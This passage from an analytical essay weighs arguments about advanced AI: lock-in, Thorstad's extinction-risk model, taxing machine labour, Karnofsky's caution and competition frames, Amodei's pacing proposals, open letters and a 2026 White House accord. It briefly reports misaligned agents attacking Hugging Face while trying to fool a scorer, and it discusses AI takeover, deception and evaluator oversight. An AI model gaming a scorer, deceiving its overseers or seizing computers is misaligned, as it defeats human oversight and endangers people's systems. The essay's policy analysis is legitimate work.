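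Karnofsky thinks his claim about humanity would hold even if lock-in didn't happen, because this could still be people's last chance to shape what replaces them. But without lock-in, the effects of that choice might fade like those of any other.

### Few things have lasted

Garfinkel doubts that lock-in is common enough to plan around. The best examples are the major religions, where some early choices have lasted for thousands of years. He finds it hard to name many other choices that have lasted even hundreds of years, and harder to find cases where people could have predicted which choice would turn out well. He also points out that a rule fixed today would have to suit a world nobody can picture. In 2018 he thought truly irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely to come soon, even if progress was rapid.

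The record is weaker evidence about whether AI could make a society permanent. Every past ruler faced limits that AI might remove, so their failures do not show what would happen without those limits. But the record is still good evidence that people are bad at judging what should last, which would be a reason to fear lock-in more if it became possible.

The fullest technical treatment is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to store a detailed set of values without loss, and to build institutions that faithfully pursued those values for millions of years, perhaps trillions. If most of the world's economic and military power supported such an institution, little on Earth could dislodge it. They do not claim that anyone will build one.

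Digital copies could be far more reliable than any a monastery could have made by copying manuscripts by hand. Suppose each copy of a constitution has a 1% chance of developing a fault before the next check, when the majority version replaces the rest. With three copies, the chance that most are faulty is about 1 in 3,400. With nine, it is about 1 in 80 million.

The calculation assumes that faults occur independently. It would fail if an attack altered every copy at once or if the original contained a mistake. Storing the words is also easier than preserving their meaning. American courts, for example, have read the same clauses differently in different periods. AI judges that returned to the same starting state before every case could avoid such drift, but only if developers had first given them the intended values. Researchers could test part of this now by checking whether an AI applied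 a written rule the same way after thousands of rounds of copying, retraining and attempts to mislead it. Present systems would have to do extremely well for the result to be good evidence about what would happen over a million years.

### The future must also be safe

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He shows that a high risk of extinction weakens the claim, often made alongside it, that extinction would be enormously bad because it would destroy a vast future. If the risk stays high, humanity probably does not have a vast future to lose.

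In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives is equally valuable and has the same risk of extinction, r. The expected number of centuries still to come, including this one, is

(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the expected number of future centuries is four. Removing all of this century's risk but none of the later risk would raise it to five. With a risk of 1%, the same change would raise it from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so a higher estimate of the risk does not make removing this century's share more valuable.

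The result is very different if the danger is temporary. The table starts from a 20% risk this century.

| How long the risk stays at 20% | Risk per century afterwards | Expected gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Forever | 20% | 1 century |
| This century only | 1% | 20 centuries |
| This century only | 0.01% | 2,000 centuries |
| Ten centuries | 0.01% | About 270 centuries |
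| Fifty centuries | 0.01% | About 1 century |

Reducing the risk therefore has astronomical value only if the risk soon falls very far and then stays low for a very long time. MacAskill agrees that if risk stays high indefinitely, the grounds for placing enormous value on reducing it "fall away". Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect such a fall.

Spreading to other planets is the most familiar reason to expect existential risk to fall, but MacAskill thinks it would help less than people suppose. The annual risk from an asteroid is already about one in 100 million. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and attributes almost two thirds of it to misaligned AI, which could follow people to a second planet. Trustworthy AI might keep the risk low by spotting new dangers early. But to stay safe for a million years, a civilisation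 would have to enforce at least a ban on doomsday weapons for that long. Belief in astronomical stakes therefore depends on a kind of lock-in, and anyone who thinks that no institution can last so long has a reason to agree with Thorstad.

His objection would be weaker if there were evidence that people can permanently reduce a danger once they understand it. Asteroids are an encouraging case, because by the time MacAskill wrote, astronomers had found all the near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across and over 95% of those larger than one kilometre. The dangers from weapons and AI are harder to reduce permanently, because other people can work against the protection. Surviving a century is weak evidence that the risk was low, since survival is only 1.25 times as likely with a risk of 0.01% as with a risk of 20%.

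### Without special concern for the far future

How much this matters depends partly on what a person values. Someone who gives future lives the same weight as present ones can reach strong conclusions from small chances, because a 0.1% chance of helping 100 trillion people counts as much as certainly helping 100 billion. In his 2019 post, MacAskill argued that a 0.1% chance of living at the hinge might therefore be enough to justify acting on it. But he later wrote that nobody has a good theory of how to value tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes. Many people would refuse to give up a certain benefit for a one-in-a-billion chance of a much larger one.

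A person who cares only about people alive now, and perhaps their children and grandchildren, can ignore most of the hinge debate. She doesn't need to know whether the twenty-sixth century will be more influential than ours, and Thorstad's objection has little force against her reasoning because it doesn't rely on a vast future. Her case for acting depends on there being a danger within a lifetime or two that people can reduce. If AI had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, cutting that to 0.9% would save eight million lives on average.

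She could therefore accept all of the labour-substitution argument, and most of the second-species argument if a takeover was likely this century. She could also keep Karnofsky's prediction of very rapid change and his worry that people would have to make hard decisions too quickly. She would have no reason to care who settles the galaxy. A dictatorship that began in 2060 would still matter to her, but mainly for its first century or so.

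It is also easier to show that an action helps people now than that it changes the distant future. MacAskill thinks altruists today can do far more for people alive at the time than they could in 1920, when there were no cheap lifesaving medicines for the very poor. Such medicines existed by the 1970s, and the campaign to eradicate smallpox was extraordinarily cost-effective. Researchers can check within years whether a medicine saves lives, and they could check almost as quickly whether a safety measure makes AI systems less likely to deceive their users.

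## What each argument recommends

The three arguments support different measures, because a tax on AI companies would not stop a misaligned system from seizing power, and a perfectly obedient system could still put most people out of work. Some of the measures also work against one another.

### Sharing the gains from machine labour

If machines did most of the work, governments would lose much of the income they now tax. Suppose that labour earns 60% of a country's income, and that the government takes 30% of labour income and 15% of capital income. As a percentage of national income, it raises

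0.30 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 24

If labour's share fell to 10%, the same rates would raise only 16.5%, while many more people would need support. The government would have to tax capital income at about 23% to get back to 24%.

A higher tax leaves owners less to reinvest. In the earlier example, AI capital that yielded $4 a year per dollar grew by 80% a year. If the government took 23% of the output and owners reinvested a quarter of the rest, the capital would grow by 57% a year. At a yield of $1, the same tax would turn growth of 5% into a slight decline. A government could therefore tax a booming AI economy heavily without ending the boom, but the same tax might prevent a boom from starting.

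Public ownership could avoid this problem. If a national fund held shares in AI companies and reinvested the profits as private owners do, growth would be the same and citizens would own part of the resulting wealth. The shares would be cheapest before the boom, when few voters would see a need to buy them. But a later government could still stop the payments.

The argument therefore also supports measures to protect political influence. A country could write a right to a share of AI income into its constitution, limit lobbying by AI companies, and require any AI that works for the police or army to refuse illegal orders. Workers have the most power to demand such rules while employers still need their labour. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep rising until shortly before they collapse, so a government that waited for wages to fall might act too late.

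### Caution and competition

Karnofsky's argument makes it important to have good institutions before anything becomes permanent, but how to act on it is much less clear. In *How to make the best of the most important century?* on Cold Takes, he describes two frames. The "caution" frame is about how people develop PASTA, and the main fear is that they will do it too fast or too carelessly. The "competition" frame is about which governments and companies get it first.

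Within the caution frame, Karnofsky ranks four ways the transition could go. The worst is misaligned AI. The second worst is a contest in which rival powers with advanced technology multiply and expand as fast as they can, and perhaps go to war. In the second best, countries negotiate, for example agreeing that each may create a certain number of digital people in a limited region of space. In the best, they delay every irreversible step while people work out what future they want, which Ord calls the "Long Reflection". The order is not strict, because a contest won by people who deliberately inflicted suffering could be worse than misaligned AI.

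Someone in the competition frame might try to speed up AI development in less authoritarian countries, or at companies with wise leaders, while someone in the caution frame might discourage investment in that development and try to build trust between the great powers. Caution can also be a reason to speed up, because a country two years ahead of its rivals could spend a year on safety and still be first, whereas a two-month lead would leave very little time for safety work. But if a country tries to build a long lead, its rivals may speed up too.

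Karnofsky takes both frames seriously but fears that people will overrate competition, because beating the bad guys is exciting and often profitable, and people tend to be overconfident about who the bad guys are. In another post on Cold Takes, he imagines trying to convince a friend that AI is both powerful and dangerous. The friend grasps only that it is powerful, and rushes off to help the right people build it. Karnofsky's account of how people react is plausible, but it is his impression rather than a survey result.

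The choice between the frames depends heavily on how hard it is to align AI with human goals. If it is easy, the first country to build advanced AI will probably control it, so it matters a great deal which country that is. If it is very hard, winning the race could just mean that the winner's AI takes over first. Karnofsky cites an informal survey of people who worked on long-term AI risk, in which some saw less than a 5% chance that alignment problems would drastically damage the future and others saw more than a 95% chance.

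Karnofsky looks for actions that would help in most scenarios. These include alignment research, research on the open strategic questions, making governments more thoughtful and inclusive, and finding more people who take these concerns seriously, especially in AI companies and governments. He doubts that money alone would achieve much, even $1 trillion. In *Call to vigilance*, Karnofsky (2021) ends his "most important century" series by asking readers to do whatever seems robustly good and otherwise to prepare for a time when they can do more.

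Even these actions can have mixed effects. One of Karnofsky's examples of alignment research is training AI with human feedback. This training made language models easier to direct, but it also later helped turn them into popular commercial products, which brought more money into the AI race.

### Testing, slowing down and stopping

People who accept the second-species argument can disagree about how drastic the response should be. If AI improves gradually and what developers learn from each system applies to the next, as Collier expects, they can test AI and correct its faults as they go. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that studying an AI too weak to take over teaches us little about one that could, better tests would not be enough, and people would have to stop building more capable systems.

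Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours testing and slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. The evaluators would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they regulate. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI followed. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

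Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when AI could not plan or deceive well enough for researchers to see what might go wrong. Now that they can study such behaviour directly, he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This answers the common objection that nobody would know how to use a delay, though his estimate of how much the time would help is an untested judgement.

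A company that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals and do little to reduce the overall danger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, though both would gain from cooperation. This problem is the main reason supporters of a slowdown ask governments to help.

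### Where the recommendations collide

If AI will make people much richer and is unlikely to take control, it makes sense to hurry. Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett, who developed much of the recent case for explosive growth, founded Mechanize in 2025 to build environments for training AI, with the aim of eventually automating all work. Amodei feels the same urgency about medicine. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

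A rough calculation shows what separates these people from those who want to wait. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, and count only people alive today. A delay of two years would cost 60 million lives. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than

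60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

Someone who puts that chance at 10% can justify the delay if it removes about a thirteenth of the risk, but at 0.5% even removing all of it would not be enough. The calculation leaves out poverty and outcomes in which people survive but lose control. Giving weight to future generations would mean that a much smaller reduction in risk could justify the delay, provided that humanity has a long future ahead.

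The growth case is not always a reason to want faster AI development. Wages collapse sooner in the faster of Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, so a worker without savings might prefer the slower one, while a shareholder in an AI company might prefer the faster one. The table shows what a person might favour if they accepted only one of the three arguments.

| Measure | Labour-substitution | Most-important-century | Second-species |
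|---|---|---|---|
| Build AI faster | For, unless workers need time to adjust | Depends on who would lead and how careful they would be | Against |
| Spread the ownership of AI capital | For | For, if it stops one group from gaining permanent power | Makes little difference |
| Alignment research | Some value, because firms want reliable machines | For | For |
| Outside testing | Some value | For | For, if tests can reveal hidden aims |
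| International slowdown | Against, unless workers need time to adjust | For, if people use the time to improve institutions | For |
| Keep advanced chips from rival countries | Makes little difference | Disputed between caution and competition | Good if the leader then slows down, bad if everyone races harder |

A person can also expect superintelligence and oppose regulating AI early. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, has taken both positions. The two are consistent if rules written in advance would probably fit the wrong technology or give governments too much power over it. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz nevertheless lists Ball among those who oppose handing the future over to AI.

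### Amodei's attempt to combine the arguments

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing around 2027, all of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as everyone else. He lists five worries a national security adviser would have. The newcomers might have hostile aims, which is the second-species argument. They might peacefully outcompete everyone and cause mass unemployment, which is the labour-substitution argument. Their inventions might change the world fast enough to destabilise it, much as MacAskill and Moorhouse fear. Terrorists could use the newcomers to cause destruction, and a dictator or company could use them to seize power.

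Amodei accepts only a moderate form of the second-species argument. He rejects the idea that training will inevitably produce an AI that seeks power, because AI systems learn many humanlike motives from human writing and do not pursue one narrow goal. But he thinks people could still lose control to an AI that became destructive for stranger reasons. It might conclude, for example, that it was playing a video game in which it had to defeat everyone else.

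In January he wanted limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger, because regulation often backfires. By September he thought the evidence justified slowing down. AI had started to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could hijack enough computers to take over the internet. He was extrapolating from one incident, in which the agents were mainly trying to fool a scorer, though similar but less severe incidents had occurred at other companies.

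In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that it can be built safely. Mowshowitz points out that the concern about authoritarian states would disappear if every country joined the pause, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one then. Mowshowitz also finds little explanation of why Amodei is confident that Anthropic can build advanced AI safely.

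Amodei is therefore trying to act on both of Karnofsky's frames. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* describes his January position as moving fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. This works only if democracies are far enough ahead to give up some of their lead for safety. To preserve that lead, he supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

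Those restrictions may make international cooperation harder. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto quotes China's *Global Times* describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. He also quotes President Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins". Both governments responded in terms of competition, although Amodei had mainly argued for caution.

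Anthropic faces a similar tension within the industry. Amodei wants companies to compete on safety, and says the leading company has the most influence over the others. He admits that staying in the lead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off if the resulting safety standards are still far too low.

### What the signatories ask for

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and controllably and the public strongly supported developing it. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reports that more than 800 well-known people had signed by the day of the statement's release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI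 Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the total later passed 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

The signatories mention unemployment and lost freedom as well as loss of control, so their concerns come from more than one argument. The safety condition depends mainly on the second-species premise that people might be unable to control such AI. The ban would not prevent labour substitution, because AI that matched ordinary workers could replace them without being superintelligent. The public-support condition depends on neither argument, only on the view that the public should make such a large decision.

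Trade unions and AI safety groups also both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the campaign group Pause AI. People who want secure jobs can support that aim, as can people who want a reliable off-switch because they fear an AI takeover.

"Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, relies more on automated research. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories start from the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research, the part of Karnofsky's argument that matters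 most here. They add that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They do not claim that AI will have hostile goals, so someone who feared only misuse or rushed decisions could also sign.

The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they do not ask for those tools to be used, and they disagree about what should happen next. The long list of names is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies take rapid acceleration seriously, but weak evidence that they support any particular limit.

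In a September 2026 letter, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further, describing coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe if companies rush to build highly capable AI before solving alignment (New York State Assembly, 2026). This relies directly on the second-species concern about control, though their examples of what is at risk are digital infrastructure and other essential systems rather than humanity's whole future.

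The White House accord of 29 September, signed by President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, commits the companies to much less. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, they agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to prevent the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee would check this work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and does not establish a common auditor or testing method.

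Someone could sign the accord without accepting any of the three arguments. They would only need to believe that AI can help people do harm or behave in ways its developers did not intend, which the summer's incidents had already shown. The accord does not mention jobs or slowing down. Its official title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but "Super Intelligence" is now the government's name for all artificial intelligence. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order to replace the older term on the same day as the accord. The title therefore does not mean that the signatories expect machines to surpass humanity. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves.

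In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI and rejected a "handover" of society to it. He asked the industry to change course and said he believed AI could give everyone more power over their own lives. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

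At the end of the month, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Companies would need safeguards in place before each further step. The proposal is close to Russell's gorilla problem, because it treats a large gap in ability as something people must prepare for, whatever the AI's goals. It would be hard to enforce without an agreed way to measure intelligence, and a system could be below the limit overall but superhuman at hacking.

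Even a successful limit would not settle what people should do with a superintelligent, aligned AI. In *AI #197*, from December 2026, Mowshowitz reports that many people in the debate reject handing the future over to AI, but that strong forces would push towards it and the known alternatives all look worse in some way. Opponents of a handover therefore need plans for both misaligned AI and gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if AI is obedient.
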